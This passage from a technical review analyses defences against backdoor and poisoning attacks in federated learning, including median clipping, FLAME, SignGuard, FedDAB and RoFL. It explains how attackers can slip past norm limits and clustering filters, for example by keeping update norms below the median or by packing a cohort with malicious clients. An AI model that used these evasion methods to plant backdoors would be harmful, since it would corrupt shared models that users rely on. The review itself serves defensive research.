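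| Dataset | No defence | Median-based clipping | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7 | 22.0 | 10.4 |
| Pets | 16.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| Textures | 34.8 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 86.2 | 79.4 |
| Food | 20.6 | 17.2 | 5.5 |

Clipping to the median norm nearly halved the attack's success rate on flowers and reduced it slightly on aircraft and food, but the rate rose on pets and textures. On average it fell only from 41% to 37%. Clean accuracy stayed within about two points of the undefended model's. The coordinate-wise median did better on every dataset, with negligible loss of accuracy. It had done badly in other experiments, but may be better suited to vectors this small.

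The increases on pets and textures may be chance, since Khan and colleagues give one figure per dataset without a measure of spread. But clipping to the median can also help an attacker whose updates are shorter than those of honest clients. Suppose four honest clients send updates of norm 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, and a malicious client sends one of norm 0.9. The median is 1.0. Before clipping, the attacker supplies 0.9 of a total length of 5.5, or 16%. Clipping shortens the two longest honest updates to 1.0 and leaves the attacker's unchanged, so its share rises to 0.9/4.7, or 19%. Rescaling every update to the median norm would raise it to 20%. An attacker who doesn't multiply its updates may well be in this position, particularly if some honest clients have unusual data.

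Khan and colleagues propose a defence that checks the clients' images instead of the norms of their updates. Each client sends the server CLIP's numerical representations of its images along with its update, and a separately trained detector checks these representations for traces of the noise. The server then drops the clients with the most suspicious images. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 1% and 8%. However, the defence relies on clients to report their images honestly, and a malicious client could send representations of clean images instead.

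Tests on language models give less evidence about updates of normal size. *BackFed* tested attacks on a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts and a tweet sentiment classifier, with 10% of clients malicious. The attacks' success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. But the attacks used model replacement, which scales up the update, so a norm limit could have countered them much as it did on images.

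### Do results for fixed bounds apply to the median?

Apart from Khan and colleagues and Lycklama and colleagues, who tested a bound of 1.5 times the median, the backdoor experiments described so far mostly use a bound that the operator sets in advance. Within a single round, clipping to a median of 0.8 is the same as clipping to a fixed bound of 0.8. A result for a fixed bound therefore carries over to the median if the bound stays close to the median norm throughout the attack. Papers often report the bound but not the honest norms, so it is hard to tell whether the bound stayed close to the median.

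In the tests Lycklama and colleagues reported, the ratio of the bound to the typical norm of honest updates explains the results better than whether the bound was fixed.

The *BackFed* results may understate what a median bound would achieve. The attacks began after the model had converged, when honest updates are usually short, so a bound that suited earlier training could have been too loose to have much effect. A median bound would have shortened about half the updates in every round. The FEMNIST results are consistent with a loose bound, since clipping differed from plain averaging by less than five points on every attack.

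Clipping to the median norm probably wouldn't have stopped the backdoors. Most of these attackers trained on mislabelled images without scaling up their updates. Clipping removes a third of an update that is 1.5 times as long as the median, and nothing from one that is shorter than the median. In the FEMNIST tests the attacker had 300 rounds, so losing a third of its contribution would be more likely to delay the backdoor than to prevent it.

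The threshold sweep in *Hammer and Anvil* is stronger evidence. If an attack succeeds at every fixed bound, from one that hardly affects training to one that lowers accuracy by 20 points, a median bound that varies within that range is unlikely to stop it. The sweep doesn't prove this, because it used eight malicious clients out of 20, and a bound that tightens late in training could behave differently from any constant one. But the results don't suggest any threshold or point in training at which the attack would fail.

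In small cohorts, a median bound can be worse than a fixed one because the server will sometimes draw enough malicious clients to raise the median. The CIFAR-10 setting in *BackFed* has 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server draws ten per round. The chance that at least half of the drawn clients are malicious is about 0.07% in a single round, and the chance that this happens at least once in a 300-round attack is about 18%. A fixed bound would still shorten long updates in such a round.

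## Combining median scaling with checks on direction and with noise

A norm limit does not change an update of ordinary length, whichever way it points. Some defences therefore remove updates that point away from the rest before applying median scaling. The server then adds small random numbers to the model's parameters to try to weaken any backdoor that remains.

These steps force a trade-off on the attacker. A backdoored update that differs strongly from the honest ones changes the model quickly, but the direction check will probably remove it. One that stays close to the honest updates passes the check but needs more rounds or more malicious clients to have the same effect.

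### How FLAME works

FLAME, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, goes through five steps in every round:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones.
2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for a group of clients whose vectors lie close together. The group must contain more than half of the cohort, and the server rejects everyone outside it.
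3. The server takes the median norm S of all the updates, including the rejected ones.
4. It clips the admitted updates to S and averages them with equal weights.
5. It adds a random number from a normal distribution to every parameter of the new global model. The standard deviation is λS, where λ is 0.001 for an image classifier and a next-word predictor, and 0.01 for a system that detects attacks on household devices.

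Because the noise is proportional to S, it shrinks as honest updates get shorter.

Earlier defences sorted the clients into two clusters and removed the smaller one. This discards honest clients in rounds without an attack. An attacker can also evade it by having some malicious clients send random models while others send backdoored ones. The random models then form one cluster, and the backdoored models are grouped with the honest ones. FLAME rejects every model outside the majority cluster, however many groups the attacker creates.

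The algorithm as printed compares whole models, although the accompanying text describes comparing updates. An implementation should compare updates. Suppose the global model is (10, 0) and two clients have the opposite updates (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their models are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Scaling up an update also changes the direction of the client's model, but not the direction of the update. Multiplying the first update by ten increases the angle between that client's model and the global model from about 6 degrees to 45.

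### What the clustering lets through

FLAME's clustering rejects many honest clients. In tests on CIFAR-10, 76% of the models it rejected were honest, and 14% of those it admitted were malicious. On next-word prediction, 78% of the models it rejected were honest, but it admitted no malicious ones. Nguyen and colleagues report these results as true positive and true negative rates, though those terms normally mean something else. They designed the clustering to remove only the models with the greatest effect and to rely on clipping and noise to handle the rest.

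A filter can also strengthen an attack by rejecting honest models. FLAME's majority cluster contains more than half of the cohort, but most of its members can be malicious. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that the malicious models filled the gap between the honest ones and the heavily poisoned ones. With the clustering alone, every rejected model was honest, about two thirds of the admitted ones were malicious, and the attack success rate was 100%.

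Those proportions imply that the server admitted about 120 models, including all 80 malicious ones. Clipping alone would have limited the malicious clients' contribution to 80S/200, or 0.4S, but the filter raised that limit to 80S/120, or about 0.67S.

The full FLAME defence still reduced the attack success rate to 0% in this test, although its clustering did almost as badly. Between them, clipping and noise must have stopped the backdoor, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Another research team reported that its attack on federated graph neural networks bypassed FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the team had implemented only the clustering and later corrected the claim.

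### Testing clipping and noise

Nguyen and colleagues compared norm bounds on the task of detecting attacks on household devices, where clients' data differ. A fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when at least 35% of a malicious client's data was poisoned. Clipping to the median norm kept the attack success rate at 0% and main-task accuracy high.

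This shows only that a badly chosen fixed bound fails. The two fixed bounds differ by a factor of 20, so a value between them might have worked. The researchers also tried half the median and 1.5 times the median, and judged that the median itself best balanced security and accuracy.

A second experiment measured how much noise it takes to remove the backdoor when 40 of 100 clients are malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then main-task accuracy, in per cent.

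| Noise per parameter | Noise only | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a level that also reduced accuracy by almost half. With clustering, the smallest amount of noise was enough. But the experiment has no run without noise, so the server may not have needed any after clustering. At a noise level of 0.08, clipping raised accuracy from 66.7% to 100%, which is puzzling because the noise was the same in both runs. Perhaps long updates that passed the filter were damaging the main task.

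Nguyen and colleagues built a naive combination for CIFAR-10 from the older two-cluster method, a fixed norm bound of 1 and fixed noise of 0.01. With this defence, the attack success rate was 51.9% and accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% with FLAME in the same setting. The naive version differs from FLAME in all three parts, so the gap can't be attributed to the median bound alone.

### FLAME's results

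Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against several published attacks. In one of these, constrain-and-scale, the attacker trains its model with a penalty for looking unusual, then scales up the update as far as it can without standing out.

| Task and attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, constrain-and-scale | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
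| Device traffic, constrain-and-scale | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pattern split among clients | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rare inputs | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, training within a norm limit | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

The result on rare inputs is the most interesting, because norm limits alone do little against backdoors on such inputs. But the attack was weak, reaching only 43% without a defence. FLAME also lowered accuracy by five points in this test, although Nguyen and colleagues report a loss below 0.4% in all experiments.

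The coordinate-wise median also reduced the success of constrain-and-scale to 0% on all three tasks. FLAME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.9%, against 50.1% for the median, but on next-word prediction the two differed by only 0.3 points. Clipping and noise without clustering removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor too, with an accuracy of 78.9%.

FLAME works only while fewer than half of the clients in a cohort are malicious. Nguyen and colleagues varied the malicious share from 25% to 60%. The attack success rate stayed at 0% while the share was below one half. At exactly one half, FLAME admitted every model, and above one half, the majority cluster consisted mostly of malicious models. They also simulated clients joining and dropping out, with 60 to 90 of 100 clients in each round and 25 malicious clients in total. FLAME stopped the attack in every round, but the malicious share could never exceed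 42% (25 of 60). The test therefore doesn't cover small random cohorts, where a malicious majority can occur by chance.

FLAME can fail with far fewer malicious clients if the attacker adapts to it, as it did with two out of 20 in *Hammer and Anvil*.

### The theorem behind the noise

FLAME sets its noise with a formula from differential privacy. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one element of its data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to a clean dataset and a poisoned one. If poisoning barely changes how likely any model is, it can't reliably plant a backdoor. They therefore call a model with enough differential privacy "backdoor-free", and use the standard formula for the noise:

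λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This reasoning needs a small ε. At ε = 0.1, probabilities can change by about 10%. FLAME uses ε values of 395 for device traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. Even at ε = 395, the guarantee allows probabilities to change by a factor of e³⁹⁵, or about 10¹⁷¹. Poisoning could then make a practically impossible outcome nearly certain, so the guarantee places no useful limit on its effect.

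The formula is also valid only for ε below 1. Attackers with nearly half of the clients can move the average by nearly S, so S is a fair measure of the change the noise has to hide. With noise of 0.01S, the true ε is then above 5,000, not the 395 that the formula gives. With noise of 0.001S, it is above 500,000.

In a second theorem, Nguyen and colleagues argue that clustering and clipping reduce the noise FLAME needs, because backdoored models with unusual directions or lengths have the greatest effect on the output. They prove this only for linear models. The output of a linear model with weights w on an input x is ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Changing the length or angle of w therefore changes the output, but this doesn't establish how much noise removes a backdoor. For neural networks, they describe such a proof as an open problem and rely on experiments.

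The noise probably can't work by hiding the attacker's contribution. The CIFAR-10 classifier has about 2.7 million parameters, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001S to each one produces a noise vector of norm √2,700,000 × 0.001S, or about 1.6S, which is longer than any clipped update. But the noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its component along the attacker's direction is typically only 0.001S. If the clustering admits all 100 clients and 20 of them push the same way, they move the model by up to 0.2S, which is 200 times the typical noise in that direction.

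If the noise removes backdoors, it must do so by disturbing the rest of the network, and the backdoor must be more fragile than the main task. That is plausible for a backdoor that the model has only just begun to learn. Nguyen and colleagues found that more noise lowers both the attack success rate and accuracy. But whether the backdoor is more fragile depends on the attack and has to be tested by experiment, since the theorem doesn't establish it.

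### SignGuard and the signs of the entries

Checks on cosines and distances can miss a malicious update made of many small changes, as in the attack known as Little Is Enough. The malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, and send the mean minus a small multiple z of the standard deviation. If a parameter's honest values have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then with z = 0.3 the malicious clients send 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. This is well within the honest range but has the opposite sign to the mean.

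Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, show that such an update can be closer to the average than some honest updates are, in both distance and angle. It does have an unusual mixture of positive and negative entries, though, and their defence, SignGuard, looks for that:

1. The server takes the median norm M of all the gradients it received and keeps those with norms between 0.1M and 3M.
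2. It picks a random 10% of the parameters and computes each gradient's shares of positive, negative and zero entries. It then clusters the gradients by these shares and keeps the largest cluster.
3. It clips the gradients that passed both filters to M and averages them.

The norm filter adds little against an attacker who knows the rule. The server drops an update of norm 3.1M but clips one of norm 2.9M to M, so the attacker sends the second and has the same influence as under ordinary median clipping. The server also drops honest updates with norms above 3M instead of clipping them.

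Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. Every client sent a gradient after each training step. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all clients had similar data. The last column gives results when the clustering also used each gradient's cosine similarity. The Min-Max attack sends a gradient as far from the honest average as possible while staying no farther from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other.

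| Attack | Plain average | Multi-Krum | SignGuard | SignGuard with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Little Is Enough | 55.9 | 42.6 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Min-Max | 23.8 | 21.2 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Reversed gradients | 79.6 | 92.4 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong labels | 92.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

SignGuard was weakest against reversed gradients. In this network, honest gradients have about as many positive entries as negative ones, so reversing a gradient hardly changes the proportions. The filters admitted 39% of the reversed gradients and only 69% of the honest ones. Adding cosine similarity reduced the share of reversed gradients admitted to 10%. Under Little Is Enough and Min-Max, SignGuard admitted no malicious gradients, so the later clipping affected only honest ones.

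All these attacks aim to ruin accuracy by shifting a large share of the update's entries. A backdoor update, however, can mostly follow the main task and change only a few parameters, so it can still have a normal mixture of signs.

### FedDAB's alignment checks

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, look for such hidden changes by examining the largest entries. Their defence, FedDAB, also changes how clients train. An extra term in the training objective keeps each client's internal representation of its data close to the global model's, so that honest updates resemble one another more. The server then computes two scores for each update:

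- its average cosine similarity to the other updates
- the share of its largest entries (the top 30%) whose sign agrees with the majority of clients, taking the last three rounds into account

The server removes any client with either score at least one standard deviation from the median. It clips the remaining updates to the median of their norms and averages them. The clipping is necessary because neither score depends on an update's norm, so an update multiplied by 100 could pass both checks.

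In the experiments, all 20 clients took part in every round. With 30% of them malicious and a fixed trigger pattern, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, was 82% under plain averaging and 0.7% under FedDAB. Zhang and colleagues then removed components one at a time. Averaged over four attacks and two degrees of difference between clients' data, the success rate was 15.2% with the cosine check alone, 6.9% with the sign check alone, and 0.8% with the full method. They never removed the clipping, so how much it contributes to the protection is unknown.

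Zhang and colleagues' robustness theorem requires fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious, but they tested shares of up to 70%. The average success rate of one attack, Neurotoxin, was 2.6% with 40% malicious clients, 6.4% with 60% and 13.7% with 70%. These rates are surprisingly low, since with a malicious majority the medians of both scores should come from malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues credit the training term, which makes honest updates cluster tightly. It also helps that the filter can reject a malicious update on either score, but an attacker who designs an update around both scores could do better than these attacks did.

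### Which clients' norms should set the median?

FLAME and SignGuard take the median over every update the server received, while FedDAB takes it over only the updates that passed its checks. This difference matters most when the checks misclassify updates.

Suppose four malicious clients that send updates of norm 100 join the seven honest clients from the earlier example, whose norms are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The table compares a perfect filter with one that admits all the malicious updates and rejects the honest ones with norms 0.6, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4.

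| Filter | Median of all updates | Median of retained updates |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the four malicious clients | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejects four honest clients | 1.2 | 100 |

When the filter fails, four of the seven retained clients are malicious, so they control the group's median norm. They can then move the average by 4 × 100/7, or about 57. If the server instead scales to the median norm of all updates, the limit is 4 × 1.2/7, or about 0.7.

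The retained median gains little when the filter works, because no malicious updates remain for it to limit. In the example, it shortens three honest updates, while the median of all updates shortens one. The retained median does better if the malicious clients send updates of almost no length, which lowers the median of all updates to 0.8 and leaves the retained median at 1.0. Even then, the only harm in using the median of all updates is that honest updates lose some of their length.

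The failure in the second row is realistic. In the FLAME test with 80 malicious clients out of 200, clustering produced such a group, with two thirds of its members malicious. Taking the median over all 200 clients kept the bound within the honest range.

The retained median would be safer than the cohort median if most of the cohort were malicious and the filter still removed them. But FLAME, SignGuard and FedDAB all identify honest updates by what most clients send, so a malicious majority tends to defeat the filter too. The server could use the smaller of the two medians, which can't exceed the largest honest norm as long as honest clients form a majority of either the cohort or the retained group. However, malicious clients who form a majority of the retained group could then send tiny updates, so that the model barely changes in that round.

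### Rounds with a malicious majority

When most of a cohort is malicious, the server needs information that doesn't come from the clients. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* describes a method in which the server holds 900 labelled images of its own. It scores each update by estimating how much the update would reduce the model's error on these images and subtracting a penalty proportional to the update's squared norm. It drops the lowest-scoring half of the cohort, takes the geometric median of the rest and clips the result to norm 1. It then trains the model further on its own images.

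In the experiments, the server drew 20 clients per round. With 60% of all clients malicious, a typical cohort had 12 malicious and 8 honest clients. If the scores separated them perfectly, dropping 10 would leave 8 honest and 2 malicious, restoring the honest majority that the geometric median needs.

The server's images were deliberately poor. For handwritten character recognition, the server used letters and digits in a computer font, and for CIFAR-10 it used photographs from another collection that contains no frogs. A model trained on the server's images alone reached only about 22% accuracy.

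The table gives accuracy on the handwritten characters when 60% of clients were malicious and data differed strongly between clients. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and the other half mislabelled their data.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Geometric median and clipping | 4.8 |
| The same, with server training | 7.8 |
| The same, with filtering | 2.2 |
| The same, with server training and filtering | 77.3 |
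| Geometric median and clipping, no attackers | 85.0 |

Neither addition helped alone, but together they restored most of the accuracy. A plausible reason is that a filter that relies on the server's images fails once the model has drifted far off course, and the server's own training prevents that drift. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under the same attack was 54%, compared with 74% without attackers.

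The method is untested against backdoors, and its filter can miss them. An update that improves the main task and also plants a backdoor on rare inputs reduces the error on the server's 900 images, so it scores well.

### Limiting updates that the server can't see

FLAME, SignGuard and FedDAB need access to individual updates. Under secure aggregation, the server has only their sum. Each client adds a random vector, called a mask, to its update, and the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together. RoFL, by Lycklama and colleagues, enforces a norm bound while keeping the individual updates hidden.

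The server needs the median norm, and clients can report their own norms. As an earlier section explained, false reports can't push the median outside the honest range. Self-reporting does allow one new attack, in which a malicious client reports a norm near zero but sends an update whose norm equals the bound. In the earlier cohort with three malicious clients out of ten, this lowers the median to 0.85, and the malicious clients supply 31% of the total length after clipping. If they report huge norms instead, the median rises to 1.15 and their share to 34%, so they gain nothing by under-reporting.

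The reports reveal each client's norm to the server. Lycklama and colleagues consider this a marginal loss of privacy and point to cryptographic protocols that compute an approximate median without revealing individual norms.

Once the clients know the bound, they clip their own updates. Each client then sends the server a commitment to every entry of its clipped update. A commitment hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. Multiplying RoFL's commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of the committed values, so the server can add up the hidden updates and open only the total.

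Each client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove that an update's norm is within the bound B, the client commits to the square of every entry and proves that the squares are correct and sum to less than B².

That isn't quite enough, because the cryptography works with remainders after division by a very large number. Suppose for illustration that this number is 101. The squared entries of the update (10, 1) sum to 101, which leaves a remainder of 0, so this long update would pass as having norm zero. The client must therefore also prove that every entry is below B, which is always true of an honest update. With B = 5, the squares of two entries sum to at most 50, which is too small to reach 101.

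A malicious client could also sabotage the masks so that they don't cancel. RoFL's commitments let the server check that the masks add up correctly. If they don't, the server abandons the round and continues with other clients. If the masks add up but a client's norm proof fails, the server discards that client's update and flags the client.

### What the proofs cost

Lycklama and colleagues measured the cost for a model with 262,000 parameters:

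- A client with a powerful processor needed 157 seconds to create the proof, and one with limited hardware needed 514.
- The server needed about 20 seconds per client to check it.
- Each client uploaded 75 MB, or 72 times as much as without encryption or proofs.

Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For the 2.7-million-parameter classifier in the FLAME experiments, each client would compute for about 27 minutes on the faster machine and upload more than 700 MB. For a language model with a billion parameters, each client would upload almost 300 GB in every round.

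In a complete training run with 48 clients and a CIFAR-10 model of 273,000 parameters, a round took 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone and an estimated 2,250 seconds with norm proofs. The researchers reduced this to 208 seconds by having clients train only 40,000 numbers, which a fixed matrix expands into a full update with the same norm, but accuracy fell from 86% to 82%. The server can also start the next round while still checking the last round's proofs, and undo the new round if a proof fails, which made training this model 39% faster.

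A version with less overhead limits the size of each entry instead of the norm. The server then checks a random sample of entries, assuming that an effective attack must break the limit in at least 0.5% of entries. A round took 131 seconds, with 85% accuracy. Sampling doesn't work for the norm, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

RoFL can't easily add a direction check like FLAME's, because FLAME compares the updates of different clients, and a client can only prove facts about its own update since it doesn't know the others'. But RoFL supports proofs of more general statements, so a client might prove that its update points in roughly the same direction as a public vector, such as the previous round's average. Lycklama and colleagues caution that their optimisations may not carry over to such proofs.

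Nguyen and colleagues used two servers to keep the direction check without revealing the updates to either server. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the update and sends one part to each server. The servers jointly run all of FLAME on the parts, with a simpler clustering algorithm. With 100 clients and the next-word model of 20 million parameters, one round took the servers about six hours. Nguyen and colleagues consider this acceptable because phones are often offline for long periods.

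The scheme also protects privacy only if the two servers don't share what they receive. Lycklama and colleagues chose a single server because industry contacts told them that companies have struggled to set up a truly independent second one, even with an outside non-profit running it.
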